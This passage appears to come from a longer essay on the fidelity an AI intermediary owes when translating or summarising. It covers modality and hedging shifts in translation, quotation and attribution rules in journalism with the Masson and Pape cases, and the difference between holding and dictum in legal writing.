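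Catford sorted shifts by grammar, for example into changes of word class and changes of sentence structure. Later scholars separated *obligatory* shifts, which the target language forces on the translator, from *optional* ones, which the translator chooses. A fidelity duty depends more on whether a shift was forced than on its grammatical form. A translator making a forced shift is in the same position as the court interpreter who has to explain "bail", and may owe her readers only a note about the change.

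### Four kinds of modality shift

*Epistemic modality* expresses how likely or certain something is, and *deontic modality* expresses what someone must, should or may do. English often uses the same verbs for both. "She must be home by now" is an inference, while "She must be home by ten" is a rule. *Evidentiality* marks how a speaker knows something, which English does with optional words such as "apparently".

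A *modality shift* changes the strength or the kind of these markings between a source and its translation. The examples below are constructed.

| Shift | Source | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | French: *Le médicament D pourrait réduire les chutes* ("could reduce falls") | Drug D probably reduces falls. | A possibility becomes a probability. |
| Weakening | German: *Das Mittel verringert wahrscheinlich Stürze* ("probably reduces falls") | The drug may reduce falls. | A probability becomes a possibility. |
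| Change of kind | English: "The patient must be taking drug D", a doctor's inference from a blood test | French: *Le patient doit prendre le médicament D* | Most readers would take the inference for an instruction. |
| Loss of the marker | German: *Das Mittel soll viele Stürze verhindert haben* ("is said to have prevented many falls") | The drug prevented many falls. | Hearsay becomes the writer's own claim. |

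A change of kind can do the most damage, because the reader gets a different sort of sentence. A French nurse who reads the third translation might give the drug to a patient who has already taken it. The reverse change also happens. If a hospital notice reads "Visitors may stay overnight" and the French version means "Visitors will perhaps stay overnight", families read a confusing prediction instead of a permission.

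Losing a marker usually makes a claim stronger, but not always. If a translator drops "undoubtedly", the author insists less than before.

### Shifts that nobody can avoid

The two Turkish endings form a small system. The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald has described a larger one in Tariana, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. Its speakers mark whether they saw an event, heard or otherwise sensed it, inferred it from visible traces, assumed it from general knowledge, or learned of it from someone else. An English writer can report that José played football without indicating how they know. A translator into Tariana has to specify this, and so adds information that the author didn't give.

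The translator can ask the author, look for clues in the rest of the text, or choose the marking that commits the author to the least and explain the choice in a note. None of these produces a neutral rendering, because the grammar doesn't have one.

Translating from Turkish into English is easier than the reverse, since English can express hearsay with "apparently" or "I'm told". But a Turkish storyteller may use the hearsay ending on verb after verb without suggesting any particular doubt. If the translator writes "apparently" each time, English readers will conclude that the storyteller distrusts the story. It would be better to establish the source once, at the start, than to translate every marker.

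In legal texts, "shall", "must" and "may" each have several meanings. "The tenant shall pay the rent monthly" imposes a duty, but "This Act shall come into force on 1 May" fixes a date. European Union directives often contain the English phrase "Member States shall take the necessary measures", where the French version uses the ordinary present tense, *Les États membres prennent les mesures nécessaires*. French lawyers read this as an obligation, but a word-for-word English translation would look like a report that the member states are already taking the measures.

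"May not" expresses a prohibition in "the landlord may not enter" and a possibility in "the landlord may not reply", and a German translator needs different wording for each. German *muss nicht* looks like "must not" but means "does not have to". An AI intermediary that translated it as "must not" in a German lease would tell a tenant that he is forbidden to redecorate when the lease only says he does not have to. A translator has to work out the sentence's legal effect first and then find the form that has that effect in the other language.

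### One article in Resolution 242

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967) is a famous case in which translation affects the scope of a claim. The Council adopted it unanimously on 22 November, a few months after Israel captured territory from Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War. There is little dispute about the modal verbs, "should include" in English and *devrait comprendre* in French. The dispute concerns an article in the resolution's first principle for a just peace, which calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" in English and *des territoires occupés* in French, where *des* combines the words for "from" and "the". A partial withdrawal would seem to satisfy the English text, while the French, taken literally, calls for withdrawal from all the territories.

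The French translator may not have strengthened anything, because French nouns usually need an article where English nouns do not. Catford reports that in a set of French texts with English translations, the French definite article corresponded to "the" in only 64.6% of its occurrences. By that count, *des territoires* alone is weak evidence that an English writer would have put "the territories". But the count includes general uses such as *l'amour* for "love", which are a poor guide to a phrase about particular places captured in a particular war. The shift was also not strictly forced, since a French drafter who wanted to leave the extent open could have written *de territoires occupés*, which is grammatical if less usual.

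Lawyers have disagreed about how to read the two texts together. Shabtai Rosenne, an Israeli diplomat and jurist, argued in *On Multi-lingual Interpretation* (1971) that the French was meant to convey exactly what the English did. His main evidence was a remark by the French representative in 1970 that each language version must be quoted in its own words, but that remark is equally consistent with a French wish to keep the French wording. *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts* (1977) rejects the idea that the English prevails because the draft was written in English. English and French were both working languages of the Council, and right after the vote France called its text "equally authentic". The article also says that the Council's records do not show whether it intended a total withdrawal.

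Dean Rusk, then US Secretary of State, later wrote that the Americans had wanted the wording a little vague, although they never contemplated that Israel would gain much territory. One government's intention does not establish what fifteen members agreed to. But if the members could agree only because the phrase was ambiguous, a translator who resolves the ambiguity changes what they adopted.

In the resolution's other versions, much depends on grammar. Russian has no articles, so the Russian text involves no choice between "territories" and "the territories", while the Spanish text that Rosenne quotes has *de los territorios*, "from the territories". German, like English, requires a choice. In the German version, the UN's translators wrote *aus (den) Gebieten*, with the article in brackets, and added a footnote giving the English and French wording, so a German reader can see what the problem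 is. An AI intermediary asked what Resolution 242 requires could explain the problem in one sentence. Answering confidently from one language version would mislead the user.

### Fewer hedges in German

English and German both have words for "perhaps" and "probably", so translators between them can usually keep a hedge, but they tend to follow the habits of the language they are writing in. *To hedge or not to hedge* (Kranich, 2011) compared English popular science articles, their German translations and articles originally written in German. The English articles used epistemic markers much more often, especially markers of mere possibility such as "maybe", while German writers preferred markers of high probability. The translations fell in between.

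In *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, Kranich and Bicsár (2012) repeated the comparison with the letters to shareholders that open companies' annual reports. They read the texts closely and counted every expression that presented a claim as less than certain, instead of searching for a fixed list of words.

| Letters | Words | Epistemic markers | Per 1,000 words | In statements about the future | Verbs such as "expect" and "believe" |
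|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 38,325 | 105 | 2.7 | 71 | 58 |
| German translations from English | 37,290 | 70 | 1.9 | 45 | 20 |
| German originals | 41,729 | 60 | 1.4 | 47 | 12 |

The translations show a statistically significant difference from the English originals but not from the German originals. Kranich and Bicsár regard this as successful adaptation to German conventions. Many hedges in such letters are there for politeness. When DaimlerChrysler wrote that "perhaps" its virtues explained its low staff turnover, it was trying not to boast, and a German reader who expects plainer speech loses little if the translation omits the word.

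That defence is weaker for forecasts, because the company does not know what will happen. If translators removed only polite hedges, statements about the future should have kept most of theirs. But the translations contain 45 markers in such statements, against 71 in the English letters, a larger proportional drop than in statements about the past and present. The fall in verbs such as "expect" and "believe" also matters, because an investor who reads "we expect sales to grow" knows whose expectation it is. Other phrases partly replaced these verbs, but an impersonal phrase such as "it is to be expected" would omit that information.

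Because these totals don't compare each sentence with its translation, we cannot tell from them which hedges translators dropped or replaced. They do suggest that German readers of translated letters see more certainty than English readers of the originals. Moving from German to English can also reduce certainty. Kranich and Bicsár cite a financial specialist who received reports from German colleagues full of things the company "will do", and who said "we soften all that" in English.

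### The same phrase in different languages

Readers may understand a translated hedge differently from the original, even when the translator uses the standard equivalent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines its probability phrases numerically, which makes this unusually easy to test. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, and "unlikely" below 33%.

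Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked 110 students in London and 84 in Jinan, in eastern China, what probability each phrase conveyed. The students in Jinan read the wording of the panel's 2007 Chinese report, which translated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng*, "impossible". Although "unlikely" can describe an event with a 30% chance of happening, 51% of these students gave the Chinese phrase a probability of zero.

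Harris and colleagues added a better translation of "unlikely", but other differences remained. The Chinese students' median estimate for "likely" was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not", and their median for "very likely" was 70%. A second study, with 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, produced the same two medians. Among students, 6% of the Chinese and 37% of the British put all seven phrases in the panel's intended order. Among park visitors, 9% of the Chinese and 20% of the British did.

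British participants also did badly. One woman in Hyde Park was overheard deciding on a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded so positive. Participants saw the phrases without a sentence about the climate or the panel's table of definitions, so the studies measure everyday understanding rather than how people read an actual report. The studies also can't separate the effect of a poor translation from differences in how Chinese and British people use such words, though the result is the same for the reader of a translation.

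*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey that David Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. The survey collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each conveyed. One group could consult the panel's table of definitions, and the other saw the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numbers next to the words improved their estimates and made the phrases more similar in meaning across languages.

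Placing the numbers next to the phrases raised the share of answers that matched the panel's meaning from 27% to only 40%, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu suggested to them that some respondents could not keep their own opinions about the climate out of their estimates. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need for a change, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the existing wording. But people who misunderstand a phrase have no reason to object to it, so half of the Chinese students would have read "impossible" without objecting.

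An AI system that translates or paraphrases an IPCC finding can easily print the probability range after the likelihood phrase. This adds nothing to the source, because the report itself defines the range.

A translator who replaces "a small probability" with "unlikely" may keep the odds but shift the reader's attention from why the event might happen to why it might not. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) reports experiments in which people mostly completed negatively worded forecasts with reasons against the event, such as "It is far from the river", and positively worded forecasts of similar probability with reasons for it, such as "It is close to the river".

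Hedges written by AI systems raise the same difficulty. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) used GPT-5 mini to word answers to factual questions with different degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Native speakers then gave a lower and an upper bound for how confident the model seemed. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain answers than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones.

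Only seven to ten people rated each language's answers. The model also wrote the hedges separately for each language, so the phrases may have differed in strength, as well as in how readers interpreted them. The study did not test machine translation. But if its pattern holds, a system could translate a confident English answer into standard Japanese without any error a bilingual editor would mark, and the Japanese reader would still be less sure of the answer than the English reader.

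### Equivalence, purpose and loyalty

If an accurately translated word can affect readers differently from the original, a translator has to decide what to preserve. Translation theorists have given three main answers, which lead to different results in the following constructed example. A trial report contains the sentence "Drug D may reduce the incidence of falls in adults over 65 (two small trials, low-certainty evidence)", and a hospital asks an AI system to turn the report into a leaflet for patients, in Spanish or in plain English.

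The traditional answer is *equivalence*, but its defenders disagree about which features must be equivalent. Catford required the two texts to relate to the same features of the situation they describe. Chesterman points out in *Catford revisited* that this makes translation the replacement of one text by another rather than the transfer of a meaning. Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators, wanted readers of a translation to respond to it much as the first readers had responded to the original.

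Under Catford's version, the AI system may change vocabulary and sentence structure but not the facts about the trials or what they support. It could write: "If you are over 65, drug D may make you less likely to fall. Only two small studies have tested it, so this is not certain." Nida's version allows further changes. If patients understand "may" as encouragement where a specialist understands it as a warning about weak evidence, the system should choose wording that leaves patients equally cautious. But the original readers were researchers, who might properly respond by planning a larger trial. That response isn't appropriate for patients, so the system needs some other way to decide which part of the effect to reproduce.

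Hans Vermeer, a German theorist, argued in the late 1970s that the purpose of a translation should determine how it is done. His approach is called *skopos* theory, from the Greek word for an aim. A translation of an advertisement may need to sell the product, while a translation of the same advertisement for a court may need to show exactly what the original promised. Vermeer still expected some kind of fidelity to the source, but which kind depends on the purpose.

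The theory of purpose explains well why a leaflet can omit the trial's statistical methods, but it gives less reason to keep the hedge. If the hospital wants to help patients decide, the AI system has to keep the uncertainty because patients need to know about it. But if the hospital wants more patients to take drug D, the theory seems to permit "Drug D helps prevent falls". A defender can rightly reply that a professional may refuse an unethical commission, but that objection comes from professional ethics, not from the theory.

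Christiane Nord, another German theorist, added *loyalty* to close this gap. She accepts that purpose guides the translation but holds that the translator also has responsibilities to the author, the client and the readers. She distinguishes loyalty from fidelity in the narrower sense of a resemblance between two texts. The translator may change a great deal but must not make the author appear to mean something the author would reject, or deceive readers about the kind of translation they are getting.

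Under Nord's principle, the AI system could explain "incidence", leave out the statistics and add advice to ask a doctor, as long as the leaflet does not attribute that advice to the researchers. It could also replace "may" with a longer explanation of the uncertainty, which the researchers would probably welcome. It could not drop "over 65" or write "Drug D helps prevent falls" under their names, even if the hospital wanted it to.

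Loyalty comes closest to a fidelity duty that an AI intermediary could follow, because it allows the rewording that patients need and still limits what the client can ask for. It is hard to apply when the author is a group whose members wanted different things, as the Security Council's members may have in 1967. A translator who cannot establish what the members all intended has good reason to keep the ambiguity or, like the UN's German translators, to show it.

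An AI system also usually has to guess what an author would accept, and some authors would accept a stronger claim than they made. A research team that hopes to attract funding might be happy to read in a leaflet that drug D prevents falls. The team's approval would not make the leaflet acceptable, because the translator also owes loyalty to the patients, who expect a leaflet about a trial to match what the trial found.

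## Quotation, paraphrase and attribution in journalism

A reporter who interviews the researchers behind the drug D trials can print their exact words in quotation marks, an option a translator usually lacks. If she paraphrases, she chooses the wording and is responsible for it. News organisations have rules for both quotation and paraphrase, and in 1991 the US Supreme Court considered how far a quotation can depart from a speaker's words before the law treats it as false.

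### What quotation marks promise

Quotation marks tell readers that the words between them are the speaker's own. In *Telling the Story*, the Associated Press, an American news agency, forbids its journalists to alter a quotation even to correct its grammar. Reuters' *Standards & Values* lets journalists delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same, and sometimes correct a grammatical error, but never reword a whole phrase. Journalism textbooks disagree more widely. According to an NC State University guide, one says reporters have to clean up quotations because people don't speak concisely, while another allows only the speaker's exact words inside the marks.

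Both agencies recommend paraphrase when a quotation is too clumsy to print. The reporter may then change the speaker's wording but not the meaning. The Associated Press wants a paraphrase to be "completely true to the original quote". It tells journalists to drop a remark that is too murky to paraphrase accurately, whereas a court interpreter has to convey such a remark.

Partial quotation is riskier than full quotation or paraphrase. Suppose a researcher says, "If the next trial agrees, we can say that drug D reduces falls, but we are not there yet." A reporter writes that, according to the researcher, drug D "reduces falls". The researcher did say those two words, and the quotation marks make the error more convincing because readers think they are reading her own verdict. Reuters requires quotations to be representative of what the speaker is saying, and the Associated Press forbids taking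 them out of context.

*Handle Quotations with Care*, a memo from the American broadcaster PBS, describes two other ways to mislead with genuine words. An editor can join fragments from different parts of an interview into a sentence that nobody spoke, or put an answer after a different question. If the researcher said "Yes, very" when asked whether she was hopeful, an editor could place that answer after "Is the drug effective?" PBS bans both practices. It allows cuts for brevity but wants producers to signal them. In text, they can do this with an ellipsis or a second "she said".

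Quotation marks can also enclose a translator's words rather than the speaker's. Reuters warns against translating a French politician's quotations in an American newspaper interview back into French, and advises reported speech instead. An AI system that uses English-language coverage to answer a French user could easily make this mistake.

### Masson's six quotations

In 1981, the board of the Sigmund Freud Archives dismissed its projects director, the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, soon after he lectured on his own theories about Freud. The journalist Janet Malcolm recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote a long article, which *The New Yorker* published in 1983 and Knopf later published as a book. One reviewer concluded that Masson was a "grandiose egotist" and stressed that his own words, rather than Malcolm's, showed it. Masson sued for libel, saying that he had not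 said some of the words attributed to him.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1991) compares six passages with the tapes.

| In the article | On the tapes | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior colleagues treated him like "an intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "a private asset but a public liability", too junior for them to be seen with | Yes |
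| He would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun" | He called Freud's library priceless, and elsewhere talked of great parties at the house and of passing women on to another analyst | Yes, though this was a closer question |
| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his roots | No |
| He called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture, and "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because it "was true" | Yes |
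| Analysts would call him, after Freud, "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | He said that no other analyst shared his position | Yes |
| A colleague asked him to keep quiet because it was "the honorable thing to do", but "he had the wrong man" | The colleague also said that silence would save face and might get him his job back | Yes |

Malcolm said she had not recorded every conversation, and that she had typed up her notes of the unrecorded ones and thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied making the statements. Because the lower courts had dismissed the case before trial, the Supreme Court had to assume, except where the tapes showed otherwise, that he was right and that Malcolm had altered his words knowingly or recklessly, but it did not find that she had.

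Because Masson was a public figure, he had to prove that Malcolm published something false, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court therefore had to decide what makes an altered quotation false.

The Court rejected Masson's argument that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar or syntax was enough. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with a recording must add punctuation and make rambling remarks intelligible. If a speaker says one name when he obviously means another, correcting the name preserves his meaning. The Court also saw no way to separate tidying from other changes without asking what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean.

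The appeals court's standard was too permissive. It protected an altered quotation as long as it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. The Supreme Court replied that quotation marks indicate to readers that they are *not* getting the writer's interpretation. If journalists could present their interpretations as quotations, readers could no longer distinguish them from what the speaker actually said.

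The Court chose a test between these two. A deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Meaning includes what readers learn from how someone phrased a remark or from the fact that they made it. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented the quotation, it could have damaged Lennon's reputation even if the Beatles were more popular.

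Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, thought the test too lenient, because it meant that "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." White argued that a writer who puts words in quotation marks asserts that the speaker used them, and that if she knows he did not, she has published a known falsehood. White's rule may be too harsh on reporters as a rule for libel, but it is a sensible rule for writing, since a writer who cannot remember the exact words can always paraphrase.

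The case went back to the lower courts. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury at a second trial found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

Even careful people can misreport this opinion. The PBS memo claims the Court "held" that an exact quotation out of context can give rise to a defamation claim, but the sentence it quotes from says only that such a quotation "can distort meaning". The Court's treatment of the "wrong man" passage supports something close to the memo's claim, but the memo presents a passing observation as a ruling. It also misnames the magazine as *New York*.

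### A dropped "alleged"

Suppose a researcher says "drug D may reduce falls" and a newspaper quotes her as saying "drug D reduces falls". The misquotation materially changes her meaning, but she would still have trouble winning a libel case. She would have to show that it damaged her reputation, perhaps by making her look careless to other scientists. If she were a public figure, she would also have to show that the reporter knew the quotation was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A reader who bought the drug because of the article would have no libel claim.

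The US Supreme Court's *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971) concerned an omission of this kind. In 1961 the US Commission on Civil Rights published a report on police violence. It summarised a complaint by James Monroe, a Black man in Chicago, that officers led by detective Frank Pape had broken into his home and beaten him. The Commission said it had not determined conclusively who was right in any of its cases. *Time* magazine told readers that field agents had carefully investigated the report's facts, then quoted the allegations at length without saying that they were allegations. Most of the quoted words were accurate, but *Time* had presented Monroe's claims as the Commission's.

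Pape sued *Time*, whose writer and researcher admitted they knew the word "alleged" was missing. In *Pape v. Time Incorporated*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit treated the issue as the "falsification of what the Report said", rather than of what had happened in Monroe's home. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for *Time*. The Commission had used these incidents as its only evidence that police brutality was a serious problem, so a reader could reasonably infer that it believed they had happened. *Time* had adopted one rational interpretation of a very ambiguous document, and the Court would not let a jury treat that as malice. It added that nothing in its opinion made the word "alleged" a "superfluity".

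In 1963 a jury found Pape liable to Monroe, who received $8,000. The verdict supports Monroe's account, but *Time* still misdescribed the Commission's position, an error it could have avoided by keeping the word "alleged."

Libel law therefore sets only a low minimum standard for journalists. It protects the reputation of the person in the story, while a fidelity duty also protects the reader. American courts deliberately tolerate some error because critics who feared ruinous damages might keep quiet, but that is no reason to apply the same tolerance to a newsroom's own rules. While Masson's case was in the courts, most editors interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word* said they would paraphrase an ungrammatical quotation instead of fixing it. Practice may be looser than the editors claimed. The media lawyer James Goodale wrote of the case that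 most journalists change quotations "a great deal of the time", without malevolence.

### Said, claimed, admitted, found

A paraphrase has no quotation marks, so the reader depends on the attribution to know whose claim it is. The attributing verb also shows what the reporter thinks of the claim. Each verb in the table completes the sentence "The manufacturer ___ that drug D makes some patients dizzy."

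| Verb | What the reader learns about the reporter's view |
|---|---|
| said | Nothing. The reporter neither supports the claim nor doubts it. |
| claimed | The reporter doubts the claim or does not want to vouch for it. |
| admitted | The reporter accepts the claim, and thinks the manufacturer would have preferred not to make it. |
| found | The reporter accepts the claim as the result of an investigation. |

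"Admitted" is the most loaded of these verbs. Even "the manufacturer did not admit that drug D makes some patients dizzy" suggests that the drug does, whereas "did not say" does not. The word also implies reluctance. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in Masson's case that people readily believe statements that damage the speaker. If the manufacturer had listed dizziness in its ordinary patient leaflet, "admitted" would make a routine disclosure sound like a confession.

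"Found" is the standard verb for research, and it fits measurements well but interpretations badly. "The researchers found that 12 patients fell" reports a count, but "the researchers found that drug D prevents falls" endorses a conclusion that they may only have suggested. An AI system that alternates between "found" and "suggested" for variety implies, without reason, that some sources are more credible than others.

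Removing the attribution altogether changes more than any verb does. Take this sentence:

> Drug D's maker said that the tablets halve the risk of falls.

If an editor deletes the first five words, the rest reads "The tablets halve the risk of falls." In Davidson's terms, the editor has cut the first utterance and kept the second. The original is true if the maker said so, even if the tablets are useless, but the shortened sentence is true only if they do halve the risk, and the newspaper is now asserting it.

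The Associated Press requires attribution for anything that someone could reasonably dispute. The BBC's editorial guidelines on accuracy (*Section 3*) state that journalists who cannot verify something should usually say so and attribute it. When they report an anonymous source's allegation, they must make clear that the source, not the BBC, is making it. Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one, which would exaggerate the evidence.

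Attribution is easiest to lose in headlines and phone alerts, where space is limited. John Daniszewski of the Associated Press points out that these short items are sometimes all that people read, so an attribution in the fourth paragraph may come too late. The same goes for alerts that AI systems write under a publisher's name.

### Exaggeration in health news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared journal articles with the university press releases and news stories about them to find out where exaggeration in health news comes from. The study covered 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the article by giving more direct advice, making a stronger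 causal claim from a correlation, or applying animal research to people.

Causal claims were rated on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranked below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranked below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives both sets of results.

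| | Advice | Causal claims | Animals to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that exaggerated, 2011 | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News that exaggerated when the release did | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News that exaggerated when the release did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Press releases that exaggerated, 2014–15 | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| News that exaggerated when the release did | 49% | 82% | 72% |
| News that exaggerated when the release did not | 60% | 16% | 9% |

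In the 2011 figures, about 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a press release that had already exaggerated. Journalists who stick closely to a release can therefore misreport the research without adding anything. Sumner and colleagues give an odds ratio of 20 for causal claims, which a careless summary could turn into "20 times more likely". Exaggeration was about four and a half times as likely when the release had exaggerated (81% against 18%).

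These studies cannot show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a press officer and a reporter might each overstate a striking result independently. Other evidence indicates that journalists get much of their science news from releases, so some influence is likely, but the size of the difference does not measure that influence. The journal article is also an imperfect baseline, since some articles already overstate their results and a few may be too cautious.

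The link for advice disappeared in the second study, probably partly because of how the researchers defined exaggeration. If a paper linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the warning counted as exaggerated advice. The lower rate for animal research may reflect an agreement among British institutions to mention animals openly in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues also cite research in which people did not consistently distinguish "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with", which are separate steps on the causal scale. Removing those distinctions lowered the exaggeration rates for 2011, but the link between releases and news remained.

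Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested the link with a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive one of two suggested changes, both, or neither. The first was to match causal wording to the evidence, using "may" or "is associated with" for correlations and "increases" or "can increase" for experiments. The second was to add a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse either change.

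The effects were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of the stories from releases assigned to the wording change and 52% of the others. The difference for the main claims, 62% against 60%, was not statistically significant. But many releases in the comparison group already used suitable wording, and press offices rejected some of the suggestions, so the two groups differed less than the researchers had intended. When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by their final wording, 60% of headlines matched the evidence after a well-worded release and 32% after the rest. This is weaker evidence because the comparison was not randomised. The trial shows that better press releases can improve headlines a little, but it is unclear whether they could do much more.

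University scientists usually approve these press releases, but in a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number said their own releases were exaggerated. A scientist's approval therefore does not make a release a safe substitute for the journal article, and an AI system that summarises a study from the release should say that it used the release.

### Selection and a clear angle

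A journalist might object that this is too much to expect of a news story, because a reporter has to choose what matters and say it plainly. Zamith notes in *Quotes and Attribution* that a story containing everything its sources said would probably be an "incoherent mess". On this view, journalism rewards the selection and emphasis that a fidelity duty would forbid, so journalistic norms are the wrong model for an AI intermediary.

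The rules permit selection within limits. Producers at PBS may condense an interview as long as they keep its meaning. According to the BBC's guidelines, omitting significant details can make a story inaccurate. In Masson's case, the trial court had treated the cut in the "wrong man" passage as a matter of editorial judgment that it could not review. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the cut made Masson seem to reject only a plea to his honour, when he had also been refusing a possible reward.

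A clear angle does not require a stronger claim. "A cheap tablet may prevent falls in older people" has an angle and keeps the hedge. In the British studies, exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to get coverage. In the trial, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had set out to adjust their claims. In an experiment that Bratton and colleagues describe, trainee journalists chose among press releases that differed in the strength of the claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices, which they most often explained by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. However, a Dutch study found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

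The objection has more force when a reporter chooses which finding to lead with. Suppose a trial set out to test whether drug D prevents fractures and found that it does not, but also recorded slightly fewer falls. A story headed "Drug D may reduce falls" could include every hedge about that result and still leave readers thinking the trial had succeeded. News rules on context and omission discourage such a story, but editors have wide discretion over emphasis, and readers expect a story to have an angle.

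A user who asks an AI system "What did this trial find?" has not asked for an angle, so the answer should start with fractures. If she asks only about falls, the system can lead with falls, but it should add that the trial was designed to test for fractures and found no benefit.

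## Stating what a legal authority decided

Whether a judge's statement is law depends partly on its status, whereas whether Drug D reduces falls does not depend on who reports the result. If two of the three judges on an appeal rule that a landlord must return a deposit in full, tenants can rely on that ruling, but they cannot rely on the same statement if only one judge makes it, in a dissent. A writer who repeats the statement without saying whether it came from the majority or a dissent therefore leaves out part of the law.

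Whether a statute gives a power or imposes a duty may depend on one verb. Under section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996, an English council "may" house a homeless applicant while it reviews its decision on the application. A barrister wrote in a court document that the section "requires" councils to do so, which turned a power into a duty. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a High Court judgment on lawyers suspected of relying on unchecked AI output, Sharp (2025) pointed out that this misstated the law.

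### Holding, dictum and dissent

*Rowe v. Hartley* is a constructed case. A statute gives landlords 30 days after a tenancy ends to return the deposit or send an itemised list of deductions. Hartley did neither, and Rowe sued him on day 45. Two of the three appeal judges ruled that Hartley had lost the right to deduct anything and had to return the whole deposit. They added:

> We doubt that a landlord who sends his list a few days late loses the right to deduct.

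The third judge dissented and would have let Hartley deduct the cost of a broken door.

A court's *holding* is its ruling on a question it had to decide, together with the reasoning necessary for that ruling. A *dictum* is a remark that was not necessary for the decision. Lawyers often distinguish the two by asking whether the result could have stood if the court had taken the opposite view. Hartley would still have lost if the judges had believed that a landlord loses his deductions when his list is slightly late, so their remark is dictum.

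Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about the case and it answers, "In *Rowe v. Hartley*, the court held that landlords who send their list a few days late can still deduct for damage." The opinion does mention such landlords, but the judges only expressed a doubt about them. No such landlord was before the court, and neither side had a reason to argue the point. If the tenant's own landlord sent his list on day 34, she may give up a claim worth bringing.

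A more faithful answer would be: "The court ruled that a landlord who sends nothing within 30 days must return the whole deposit. It also suggested, without deciding, that a list sent a few days late might be treated differently." This version includes the dictum because lower courts often follow a higher court's considered remarks, and the tenant's landlord will probably quote this one.

Even the holding can be hard to state. It could be read narrowly, to cover only landlords who have sent nothing by day 45, or broadly, to cover every landlord who misses the deadline, although the judges' remark counts against the broad reading. Later courts will choose between these readings, so a summary that gives the facts of the case serves the tenant better than one that states only a rule.

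Dissents are easy to misattribute to the court because courts usually publish them with the majority opinion. Arguments that judges describe in order to reject are also easy to misattribute. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a lawyer had filed briefs full of quotations invented by AI. The California Court of Appeal's opinion quotes the lawyer's excuse that "substantive legal authorities remain sound regardless of citation format irregularities" and then rejects it. An AI system that attributed those words to the court would report the opposite of what it decided, even though the quotation was accurate.

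A holding also binds only some courts. Courts must follow the holdings of higher courts in their own system, which lawyers call *binding* authority. A decision from another American state is only *persuasive*, so a judge may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. Publication can matter too, as in California, which generally forbids lawyers to cite unpublished appeal opinions as authority. The *Noland* judges wrote that such a straightforward appeal would not normally warrant publication, but they published their opinion as a warning about AI. By November, another panel of the California Court of Appeal had relied on it in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025).

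When a later court overrules a decision, the text of the original opinion stays the same, as it did when the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Lawyers therefore check a case's later history in a separate index, called a citator, before they rely on it. An AI system that works only from the opinion can paraphrase it accurately and still misinform the user about current law. French lawyer Damien Charlotin's database of AI errors in court, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has a category for this. One entry, from January 2026, concerns a self-represented litigant in the Kansas Court of Appeals who relied on an overturned case.

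### How lawyers mark status

American legal writers put a *signal* before a citation to show how the authority relates to the point they are making.

| Signal | Relation of the authority to the writer's point |
|---|---|
| None | The authority states the point directly, or is the source of a quotation. |
| *See* | The authority clearly supports the point, but the reader has to draw an inference. |
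| *See, e.g.,* | The authority is one of several that support the point. |
| *Cf.* | The authority supports a different point, similar enough to help. |
| *But see* | The authority supports the opposite view. |

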